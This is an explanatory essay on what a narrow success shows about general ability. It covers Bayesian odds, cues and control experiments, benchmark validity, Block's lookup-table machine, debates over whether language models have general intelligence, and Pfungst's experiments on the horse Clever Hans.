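# What a narrow success shows about general ability once its mechanism is known

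## How one success counts as evidence of broad ability

A person who can multiply two eight-digit numbers can usually do many other things, such as long division, reading a train timetable or learning a new card game. A pocket calculator multiplies the same numbers faster and more accurately, but nobody expects it to learn a card game. Each has a narrow success, meaning good performance on one task or a small family of tasks. Only the person's success is a reason to infer general ability, the capacity to do well on many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Since the answers are the same, the difference has to come from the mechanism, which is the process a system uses to produce its answers, including any outside help.

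Psychologists who study animals and infants have argued for over a century about whether one success is evidence of broad ability, and people who test AI systems now argue about it too. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses chess to contrast people with machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and must have a general ability to learn that they could have used to acquire other skills. People's mental abilities also tend to go together, which strengthens the inference. A machine may have acquired its skill in some other way, and then the inference has no basis. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that when people hear that a robot or an AI system has performed some task, they still credit it with the competence of a person who could do the same.

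### Robustness, transfer and method reuse

"Broad ability" can mean at least three things, and a success may strongly support one of them while giving no evidence for the others. Robustness means that the same system keeps succeeding on variants of the same task. Transfer means that the same system succeeds on different tasks. Method reuse means that the same design or training procedure succeeds when someone uses it to make a new system for a different task.

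The calculator is extremely robust. It gets every product right that fits on its display, whereas a person makes more mistakes as the numbers get longer. It shows almost no transfer to other tasks, but the method behind it is reusable, because engineers who can build a circuit that multiplies can build others that divide or take square roots. A gifted pupil is nearly the opposite case. The pupil's success at multiplication is a reason to expect success in other subjects, but it is little evidence that the same lessons would work for another pupil.

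Each of these conclusions can hold without the others because they depend on different facts. Robustness depends on whether the process works across the whole class of cases or only on those somebody tried. Chollet notes that the winning models on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, often fit the contest data too closely to be usable on real versions of the problem. Transfer depends on whether anything in the process is useful for other tasks. Method reuse depends on facts outside the finished system, namely how much of the work the builders would have to redo and whether the new task offers what the old one did, such as plentiful examples or a clear score. Chollet thinks that people who are impressed by a chess program often confuse the process of writing it, which took intelligence, with the program that resulted.

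### The odds after a success

How far one success should move an observer is a question for Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Write A for the hypothesis that a system has the ability in question and S for the success. Then:

P(A | S) / P(not A | S) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(S | A) / P(S | not A)]

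The odds of ability after the success equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the success if the ability is present divided by its probability if the ability is absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the likelihood ratio of a positive medical test as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The same formula applies to passing a test of ability.

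Suppose an observer starts at 10%, and thinks that a system with the ability would pass the test 90% of the time and a system without it 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 18 gives 2 to 1, or about 67%. That figure changes a lot with what the observer knows about other ways to pass:

| What the observer knows | Chance of success with the ability | Chance of success without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of ability after a success |
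|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to suspect a cue | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 67% |
| Even chance that a cue is present | 0.90 | 0.475 | 1.9 | 17% |
| A cue is present | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 10% |
| A control has removed the cue | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 91% |

A cue is a signal that gives away the answer without the ability under test. The horse Clever Hans, for example, used small movements of the questioner's face to know when to stop tapping out a sum. If a cue lets a system without the ability pass 90% of the time, success is equally probable with or without the ability, and the observer's estimate returns to 10%. It doesn't fall to zero, because the cue only makes the test uninformative, and a system that could have used it may also have the ability. This calculation assumes that the cue is equally likely to be present whether or not the system has the ability. If weak candidates were twice as likely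 as able ones to bring a crib sheet into an exam, finding one would itself be evidence against ability and would lower the odds to 1 to 18, or about 5%.

In practice, observers rarely know for certain whether a cue is present, and even a 50% suspicion removes most of the evidence that a success provides. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because a cue present on one trial is present on all of them. However long the run of successes, the likelihood ratio stays below 2 and the probability of ability below about 18%. Success on a single trial of a control experiment, a version of the test that removes one possible explanation of success, is much stronger evidence. In the table, the control cuts the chance of success without the ability to 1%, and the system still succeeds. Controls often make a task harder for everybody, but even if this one also cut the able system's chance of success from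 90% to 50%, a success would still put the probability of ability at 85%.

Learning the mechanism can change the prior odds as well as the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a doctor's diagnosis, which depends on background claims about how each disorder affects a blood test and how common each disorder is in the patient's group. Facts about how a system was built can likewise affect both the ratio and the prior. An observer who learns that engineers built a system for this one task might cut the prior from 10% to 1%, and a likelihood ratio of 18 then raises it to only 15%. Another, who learns that the system trained on a wide range of tasks, might raise the prior to 30% and end at 89%. For a pocket calculator, both the prior and the likelihood ratio are low, because hardly any device of its kind has general ability and a device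 without general ability multiplies correctly anyway. The calculation has to be done separately for each conclusion, however, since a few hundred correct products of random size are still excellent evidence that the calculator is robust.

By the odds form, knowing how a machine succeeded counts against its having an ability only if a system without that ability could have succeeded by the same means. Chollet quotes Pamela McCorduck's complaint that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Their reply needs more support than the fact that the computer's means differ from a person's. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call the assumption that such a difference is enough "mechanistic chauvinism". Their example is a language model that has learned a general procedure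 for addition, different from the one people use; it can add, and may add better than people do.

Chollet takes the stricter view that, if intelligence lies in acquiring skills, skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range. That seems right if "demonstrates" means "proves", but skill at other tasks can still be evidence of intelligence. A success that no narrow method is likely to produce has a high likelihood ratio whatever the task is, though it is hard to know that no narrow method would work.

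### What there is to know about a mechanism

A system's design and training history are often the easiest things to find out about it. Chollet argues that developers can reach any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so the skill alone is little evidence of how the system would do elsewhere. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012) discuss a small program that did relatively well on IQ tests. It was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work. They attributed its success to the tests, which had been refined for people over a century. Legg and Hutter (2007) had already noted in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that an IQ test assumes the person taking it isn't a collection of special-purpose algorithms for IQ questions, and that assumption fails here. With language models, the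 usual worry is that the training text included the test questions or close variants of them.

A system's algorithm, when known, is more informative than its score. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a giant table of memorised sums with a general procedure for addition. Both give the same answers for every sum in the table, but only the procedure can handle other sums. A programmer can read an ordinary program's algorithm from its code, but nobody writes a neural network's algorithm. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers are right, and researchers then have to reconstruct what it learned. They have done this for networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Nanda and colleagues in which a network had already formed a general circuit for the task, but memorised answers still interfered with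 it. The network's score on new sums therefore understated what it had learned until a later phase of training removed the memorised answers.

Outside help is easy to overlook because the answer doesn't show it. The help may be a hint from a person, a calculator, or a language model's harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or instructions. A success with such help is still real, but it is a success of the model with its tools, so transfer depends partly on whether the same help is available for the next task.

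When none of this is available, errors can still help show how a success was produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a proposal by the psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues to record an animal's errors, limits and biases ("signature testing") as well as whether it passes ("success testing"), since very different processes can produce the same pass but are less likely to go wrong in the same places. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which grew out of a lecture at a 2025 machine-learning conference, gives an example from AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 made more mistakes on a task when the right answer was a rare piece of text than on an equivalent task with a more common answer. That difference would be expected from a system trained to predict the next piece of text, but not from a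 procedure that simply worked the answer out.

### Performance and competence

Tests can underestimate a system's ability as well as overestimate it. Cognitive scientists handle both errors with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between performance and competence. Performance is how well a system does on a task. Competence, as Millière and Rathkopf define it, is the system's capacity to meet the task's standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, while one who knows the material can panic and do badly.

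Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes how infants' poor control of their hands can hide what they know. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but when researchers showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, they stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the case that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

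The odds form also applies to failures. On the figures above, a system with the ability fails 10% of the time and one without it fails 95% of the time, so a failure lowers the observer's probability that the system has the ability from 10% to about 1%. If some irrelevant difficulty in the test makes 60% of able systems fail, a failure lowers that probability only to about 7%.

Tests of language models often include difficulties irrelevant to the ability being tested. One way to test whether a model is sensitive to grammar is to ask it which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". Another is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Models often score better on the direct comparison. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found the same pattern in analogies, reflective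 reasoning and word prediction, with the widest gap for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Comparisons with people can be unfair for a related reason. In one study of deeply nested sentences, people did better than the models, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

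It isn't always clear which difficulties are irrelevant to the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat average human performance on letter-string analogies (if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *pqrs* become?). Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and told the models the new order, and the models' scores fell well below people's. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a tool for running code, so the low scores didn't show a failure of analogy. Both sides accept that the models' success wasn't robust, but they disagree about whether the failure was in analogy or in counting, and nobody can tell from the scores without some knowledge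 of how the models produced them.

### Construct validity

The underlying question in that dispute is what the test measures. Psychologists use the term "construct" for an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or intelligence. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. In terms of the odds, a system is very likely to pass a valid test if it has the ability and very unlikely to pass if it doesn't.

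A test's validity depends on who takes it. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog a well-validated intelligence test for people. The dog scores zero, partly because it can't read, though dogs clearly have some intelligence. The opposite mistake is to infer broad ability from a calculator's score on an arithmetic test, which is a fair guide to a child's wider abilities but no guide to a machine's.

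A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report language models' benchmark results as if they were capabilities. For example, they treat a good score on mathematics problems as an ability to reason mathematically. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

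One of their examples also involves multiplication. Some benchmarks borrow questions from competitions that students take without calculators, and the question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore doesn't predict how a model will do on the same kind of problem with larger numbers, so the borrowed questions don't test even robustness, let alone transfer.

Burden proposes reporting a measure that would support a prediction. For example, the percentage of mazes a system solves depends on how hard the test mazes were. The largest maze size it solves reliably is a property of the system, and gives someone with a new maze a reason to expect success or failure.

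## Block's lookup table and the limits of judging by behaviour

People disagree about what intelligence is, which makes it hard to show that a test measures it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) tried to avoid this disagreement by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one about behaviour. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine replaced the man. In the simpler version now called the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

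Turing treated success in the imitation game as enough for his purpose, but he didn't treat failure as proof that a machine can't think, since a machine might think so differently from a person that it played badly. He predicted that within about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. He also considered the worry that a machine might only be repeating what somebody had put into it. He pointed out that examiners already use oral exams to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why "a summer's day" couldn't be "a spring day" or "a winter's day", and continues with similar questions that somebody who had only memorised the sonnet would soon be unable to answer.

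### A machine that has memorised every conversation

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that had memorised the answers to the follow-up questions too. People could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. Programmers pick out and record every string in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

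The machine has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator could have typed, so its success doesn't depend on lucky questions or gullible judges. Block still says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that being able to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

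This doesn't commit Block to saying that intelligent beings must work as people do. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology is very different from ours. It would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. The lookup machine's problem is that its processing lacks "richness", though Block admits he can't say much about what richness is.

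### The size of the table

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. With 30 symbols to choose from, the number of possible strings of 1,000 characters, which is less than 200 words, is

30^1000 = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 30) ≈ 10^1477

Most of these are gibberish, but if only one in 10^1000 were worth storing, there would still be 10^477. Block gives a similar estimate for a whole hour. He assumes 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour's test, giving 10^1500 conversations. A smaller design stores a tree with one reply to each possible remark, so only the interrogator's choices multiply. If the interrogator types half of the 1,000 characters, the tree still has about 10^739 branches.

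Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10^122 bits on any observable process. Even at one bit per string, a table of all possible strings would reach that limit at about 82 characters, or one line of text. Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*, also accounts for the time signals need to cross such a large store. He wrote in a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a memorising machine could pass a test lasting no more than a few seconds.

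Any real machine that passes a long and varied test must therefore have compressed the list of answers into something much smaller, by storing rules or patterns instead of the separate cases they cover. The same reasoning applies to arithmetic. There are 10^16 ordered pairs of numbers of up to eight digits, and a gigabyte of memory has less than one bit for every million of them. A one-gigabyte program that correctly adds pairs chosen at random can't have memorised the sums, so it must be using some regularity in how numbers add.

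What compression shows about a system's abilities depends on what the system has compressed. The adding program's small size is evidence that it is robust, but not that it can do anything except add. Conversation covers far more subjects, and critics of the philosopher John Searle used this to answer his argument that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. As Aaronson tells it, they accepted that a giant table wouldn't understand its replies, but thought that a compact program would be different, because its compactness could be explained only by supposing that it contained representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds the argument interesting but won't commit himself on whether such a program would be conscious.

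Limited memory rules out the complete table, but not a partial one combined with some tricks. Block points out that most people in a long Turing test would misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them might need relatively few stored conversations. It could fill the gaps with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. A sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" ELIZA took about 200 lines of code, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The argument from memory is therefore strongest when the questions are unusual, because a machine might be able to store answers to much of what people usually ask.

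Block's main reply to the objection about size is that his machine need only be logically possible. One conceivable counterexample refutes the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity for sensible replies, whether or not the machine would fit in the universe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding a condition that the system must avoid an exponential explosion. In the table, every extra character the interrogator may type multiplies the number of entries by 30. Block answers that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adds it has already accepted psychologism. The condition may also be wrong, because human brains may only postpone such an explosion long enough to cope with ordinary life, in which case a strict version would count people as unintelligent.

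Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block is right about logical possibility, but argues that a pass can still be statistical proof that a machine isn't a memoriser, given very weak assumptions about what is physically possible. That seems to be enough for anyone testing a real machine. Shieber concludes only that Block's argument fails to show that the Turing test is an insufficient test of intelligence, not that the test is sufficient.

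### Two reasons to care about mechanism

Block claims that the mechanism is part of what makes a system intelligent, so two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and only one of them be intelligent. A more modest claim is that the mechanism matters because it helps to predict what a system will do in untried situations. In Shieber's analogy, people who reject the Turing test think of intelligence as being like a cold, where somebody can have all the symptoms without the germ. Those who accept the test think of it as being like fluency in Italian, where somebody who has just talked for an hour in perfect Italian can't sensibly be accused of faking it.

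In practice the two claims usually go together. Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are no evidence of Jones's intelligence, as Block says, and they are also a poor guide to how he would do against one grandmaster alone. The claims diverge only when two systems would behave identically in every situation, and then no further test could settle which claim is right. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, rejects his explanation even for the lookup machine, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

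The modest claim is enough for robustness, transfer and method reuse. For one hour, the lookup machine would be perfectly robust and would do well on any task that somebody could set in typed conversation, including sums, chess problems and sonnets. By the usual behavioural standard, it would have general ability. Knowing the mechanism would still help an observer predict that the machine would produce no replies in the second hour, that its replies would not reflect anything that happened after the recording, and that a second machine with a different personality would take the programmers nearly as much work as the first.

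### Can behaviour be no evidence at all?

*AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines a more sweeping rule, that behavioural tests are no evidence of a general cognitive ability in an AI system unless there is a theoretical reason to think the ability present or absent. The rule is meant to guard against people's tendency to see minds everywhere, as ELIZA's users did. Rushing attributes the rule to the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and to the psychologist Gary Marcus. For Bender and Koller, the feature that would make behaviour informative is "symbol grounding", a connection between words and the things they refer to. For Marcus, it is a certain kind of structured internal representation.

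Rushing puts the rule in terms of probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis that a system has the ability, E its success on the test, and A the presence of the theoretical feature (A no longer stands for the ability). The sign ¬ means "not". The rule then comes to four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H). Success alone is no evidence of the ability.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If the feature is present, success is evidence of the ability.
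3. P(H | ¬E, ¬A) < P(H | ¬A). If the feature is absent, failure is evidence against the ability.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). After a success, learning that the feature is present makes the ability more probable.

Rushing's Proposition 1 is that anyone who accepts all four claims must accept that P(A | ¬E) > P(A | E), which means that a failure is better evidence of the feature than a success. The proof uses a symbol for the probability of the ability in each of the four possible cases. The numbers are an example.

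| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | p = 0.9 | r = 0.3 |
| Failure | q = 0.6 | s = 0.1 |

Let x be P(A | E) and y be P(A | ¬E). The probability of the ability after a success is xp + (1 − x)r, and after a failure it is yq + (1 − y)s. Subtracting and rearranging gives

P(H | E) − P(H | ¬E) = y(p − q) + (1 − y)(r − s) + (x − y)(p − r)

Since P(H | A) is a weighted average of p and q, condition 2 means that p is greater than q. In the same way, condition 3 means that r is greater than s, and condition 4 that p is greater than r. Condition 1 makes the left-hand side zero. The first two terms on the right have a positive sum, so the last term must be negative. Since p − r is positive, x must be smaller than y, which is the proposition.

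Suppose that P(H) is 0.4 in the example. Condition 1 then requires 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.4, so x = 1/6, and 0.6y + 0.1(1 − y) = 0.4, so y = 0.6. An observer who followed the rule would think a system only 17% likely to have the feature after watching it succeed, but 60% likely after watching it fail. This happens because success raises the probability of the ability whether or not the feature is present. The overall probability can stay at 0.4 only if success also makes the feature less likely, by just enough to cancel that increase.

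Rushing calls this absurd, because it implies that a rubbish bin's failure to answer questions makes it more likely to have symbol grounding, while a student's success makes the student less likely to have it. People who care about such features think they help to produce the behaviour, so success ought to count as evidence that the feature is present. Rushing finds that dropping condition 2, 3 or 4 would be just as unacceptable to the critics, and concludes that condition 1 must be dropped.

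A weaker rule would be that behaviour alone is *very little* evidence. Rushing takes this to mean that P(H | E) − P(H) is a tiny positive number ε. The gap between the probability of the ability after a success and after a failure is then ε divided by the probability of failure. If that gap is large, failure must have been very improbable, so the observer must already have expected sophisticated behaviour. If it is small, Rushing argues, the absurd result still follows in most cases. It is avoided only if success makes even less difference than this small gap in at least one of the two groups, the systems with the feature or those without it.

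This second argument is much less convincing, because critics can escape it by taking a position close to the one they already hold. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a system has the feature. Systems with it pass the test 90% of the time, and systems without it 30% of the time. If the system has the feature, the probability that it has the ability is 90% after a success and 10% after a failure. If it lacks the feature, the probabilities are 0.2% and 0.1%. A success then raises the probability of the feature from 1% to 2.9% and the probability of the ability from 0.9% to 2.8%. Both rise, as they should, but only slightly, because the observer was already nearly sure that the feature was missing. The odds of the ability have still tripled, so the observer ought to take a run of independent successes seriously.

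It's also doubtful that the critics hold even the original rule. Rushing quotes Bender and Koller as saying that a system trained only on the form of language "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". In their thought experiment, an octopus listens in on messages between two people on islands and learns to imitate one of them. It manages small talk but has trouble when the other person asks about something new, such as a coconut catapult. Marcus also counts a game-playing program's failures on slightly altered games as evidence against its having the relevant concepts. But the probability of the ability before a test is a weighted average of its probabilities after a success and after a failure, so if failure would lower it, success must raise it. Bender, Koller and Marcus are better understood as saying that a system without the ability would pass most of the usual tests anyway. That is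 a claim about the likelihood ratio of particular tests, so it can be true of small talk without being true of questions about coconut catapults.

### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2026) argued that behavioural tests already show general intelligence in large language models. By general intelligence they mean breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). According to Johnson's article for the university, they don't require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike mind, since no person is perfect or universal. They don't require a body either, and cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

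Their evidence comes in tiers of increasing difficulty. The lowest is the Turing test. Other researchers at the university reported in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, which was better than Turing had predicted. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They argue that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we ask no more than this before crediting a person with general intelligence.

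One objection is that we know much more about people. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, thinks that behaviour is indispensable evidence but can't establish on its own that a machine reasons or understands. When a person claims to be in pain, we also know that they have a nervous system, a childhood and an evolutionary history like ours, and a machine has none of these. This is a serious problem for inferring many abilities from one, but less serious for Chen and colleagues, who don't have to infer success in mathematics from success in conversation because the same models have succeeded at both. That is direct evidence for a good part of general ability, though it is still unclear how unfamiliar those tasks were to systems trained on so much human writing.

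Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* with a letter called "Statistical approximation is not general intelligence". *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version, argues that general intelligence has always meant flexible and reliable competence in new situations, and that benchmark scores don't establish it, partly because developers can train models on the tests. The three also discount the solutions that models had found by then to isolated open problems in mathematics, which they put down to quick searches through existing techniques, sometimes on problems that had stayed open because few people had tried them.

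Their reply makes two claims. The first is that success on tasks is "not sufficient evidence" of general intelligence, which is reasonable, though success could still be strong evidence. The second is that behavioural similarity alone gives "no insight" into whether a system's processes support judgement or reliable generalisation. This is close to Rushing's condition 1, and their own examples count against it. In one, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but the models stayed confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while people hesitated. In another, medical models remained accurate when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the test conditions. Both findings come from observing the models' behaviour. A system that answers correctly without the information it should need is probably using a shortcut, so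 a correct answer in that test is evidence against its having the ability.

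## Clever Hans, the horse that read its questioners

The horse Clever Hans answered questions correctly in front of thousands of spectators, and experiments on his behaviour alone were enough to show how he did it. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) gives the fullest account of these experiments. Oskar Pfungst, who worked under the psychologist Carl Stumpf at the University of Berlin, ran most of them in the autumn of 1904.

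Hans's owner, a retired mathematics teacher called von Osten, exhibited him in a Berlin courtyard at around noon each day and never charged a fee. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head. When asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10, for 9/10. He also told the time, gave the weekday of any date, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced teachers judged him to be at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Von Osten had taught him for four years with wooden pins and a counting frame, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots.

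Most critics suspected secret signals from von Osten, but Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. Schillings, a zoologist and explorer, came as a sceptic and soon got correct answers himself. Pfungst thought deliberate training very unlikely, partly because von Osten couldn't have known that strangers would make the same signals he did. Stumpf recalls that the first time Hans failed with his view blocked, von Osten was astonished and flew into a rage at the horse.

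In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and Stumpf, reported unanimously that they had found no tricks. They also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar" and called for a scientific investigation. They took no position on whether Hans could think, though many people believed they had said he could.

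### Questioners who didn't know the answer

Pfungst first tested whether Hans could answer when nobody present knew the answer. The experimenters held up number cards that only Hans could see. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so only Hans heard both. They mixed these trials with others in which the questioner knew the answer, because a tired or sulky horse would do badly in both kinds.

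| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

A fair test of Hans required that neither the questioner nor any bystander know the answer. In one series Hans gave the right weekday for 4 dates out of 14, but his groom was standing by and knew those four answers. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, which the groom couldn't work out, Hans failed.

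Von Osten explained such failures by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for him. Blinders could test this explanation, because they could hide a questioner who did know the answer. With large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 when he couldn't. In another 11 trials, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen anything, because the horse strained so hard to look round.

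An earlier set of blinders had been too small. In 39 of the 108 trials with them, it was doubtful whether Hans could see the questioner, and he got 72% of those 39 right. Anyone who counted them as trials in which he could not see the questioner would have concluded that he answered correctly about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner. Pfungst thought several observers had made this mistake.

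### From a possible cue to the cue Hans used

By this point it was clear that Hans needed to see somebody who knew the answer, but it wasn't clear what he was looking for. People had already suggested that his cue was von Osten's hat, von Osten's hand in the carrot pocket, a smell, or rays from the brain. Stumpf had expected a faint whisper through the nose. Morgan's canon is the rule that psychologists shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one would explain its behaviour. It favoured all of these explanations over arithmetic but couldn't show which was right.

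Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upwards, and Hans stopped. Pfungst later estimated the jerk at no more than a fifth of a millimetre. Other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it. A questioner could turn his back on the horse and still get an answer, although accounts of the case often say that Hans read faces.

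The questioner's head jerk might have been a reaction to the horse's stopping, so the experimenters timed both with stopwatches. When Schillings or Pfungst asked the questions, the questioner's head nearly always moved before the horse stopped. Von Osten's movements were so small that his results were much less clear.

The strongest evidence came when Pfungst made the movements on purpose. When he lowered his head a little, keeping his body upright, Hans started tapping in 29 trials out of 30. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Moving his head sideways had no effect. Leaning further forward made Hans tap faster in 31 trials out of 34. Von Osten leaned further forward when he expected a large number, so Hans tapped large numbers faster. Admirers had noticed this and supposed that Hans knew how far he had to go.

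Hans's accuracy also depended on how far away the questioner stood. Questioners usually stood within half a metre of him, and he remained accurate up to three and a half metres. He was right only a third of the time between four and four and a half metres, and never right beyond that. Von Osten was the questioner in most of these 70 trials, and thought that they were testing the horse's hearing.

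Von Osten had already tried to show that Hans could hear questions spoken only in the mind. When he blocked the supposed sound, 19 of 20 answers were wrong, and when he let it through, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the experiment and got correct answers even with the sound blocked. Von Osten's experiment had not removed the real cue, his own movements, which his expectations had apparently changed.

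Hans's mistakes fitted the same explanation. In one series, when Schillings was concentrating, Hans got 87% of 31 answers right, and every error was one tap too few. In another, when Schillings was nervous and distracted, Hans got 40% of 40 answers right, and another 40% were one tap too many. A questioner who jerked his head too early or too late would produce this pattern, whereas weak arithmetic wouldn't.

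Pfungst had the most trouble explaining seven cases in which Hans was right and the questioner was wrong. Count zu Castell, for example, thought the date was the seventh, but Hans correctly tapped 8. Pfungst attributed most of these cases to lapses of concentration that happened to cancel the questioner's mistake, though he had too little information to explain three of them. Compared with his controlled trials, they are weak evidence that Hans could do arithmetic, because people remembered and retold them for being striking.

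### Pfungst in the horse's place

Pfungst then took the horse's part in the laboratory. Twenty-five people, one at a time, concentrated on a number while he tapped with his hand until he saw a signal to stop. All but two made the same kind of involuntary head movement, and none worked out what he was watching. In another experiment, twelve people thought of words such as "up", "left" or "yes", and he guessed right in 73% of 350 trials. He also attached levers to the heads of four people to record their movements on smoked paper. The average jerk was about a millimetre, and he reacted to it in about 0.3 seconds, the same as his estimate of Hans's reaction time.

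These experiments explained why strangers could get answers from Hans, which had been the best argument against a signal. People who count intently towards a number tend to relax when they reach it, and their heads move. A human "horse" could also compare notes with the questioner. Pfungst, playing the horse, once stopped at 3 when the questioner had meant 4. The questioner had separately written that the tension had made it impossible to get beyond 3.

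### What the discovery cancelled and what it added

The questioner's cue was enough by itself to produce Hans's correct answers, so his successes with it, on every subject from fractions to music, don't change the odds that he could do arithmetic. Few cases are as clear, because the cue explains nearly all of his success. In Pfungst's series, Hans scored 90 to 100% with the cue and at most 10% without it. His failures without the cue lower the odds, since a horse that could add would still have had everything it needed to answer.

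Stumpf argued that if four years of such patient teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thought, philosophers were right to deny it to animals, at least up to the hoofed mammals. Pfungst was more cautious, partly because domestication might have dulled the minds of horses. The lessons were also a poor test of whether Hans could learn arithmetic, because he got his carrot whenever he stopped at the right number, and he could do that just by watching von Osten's head.

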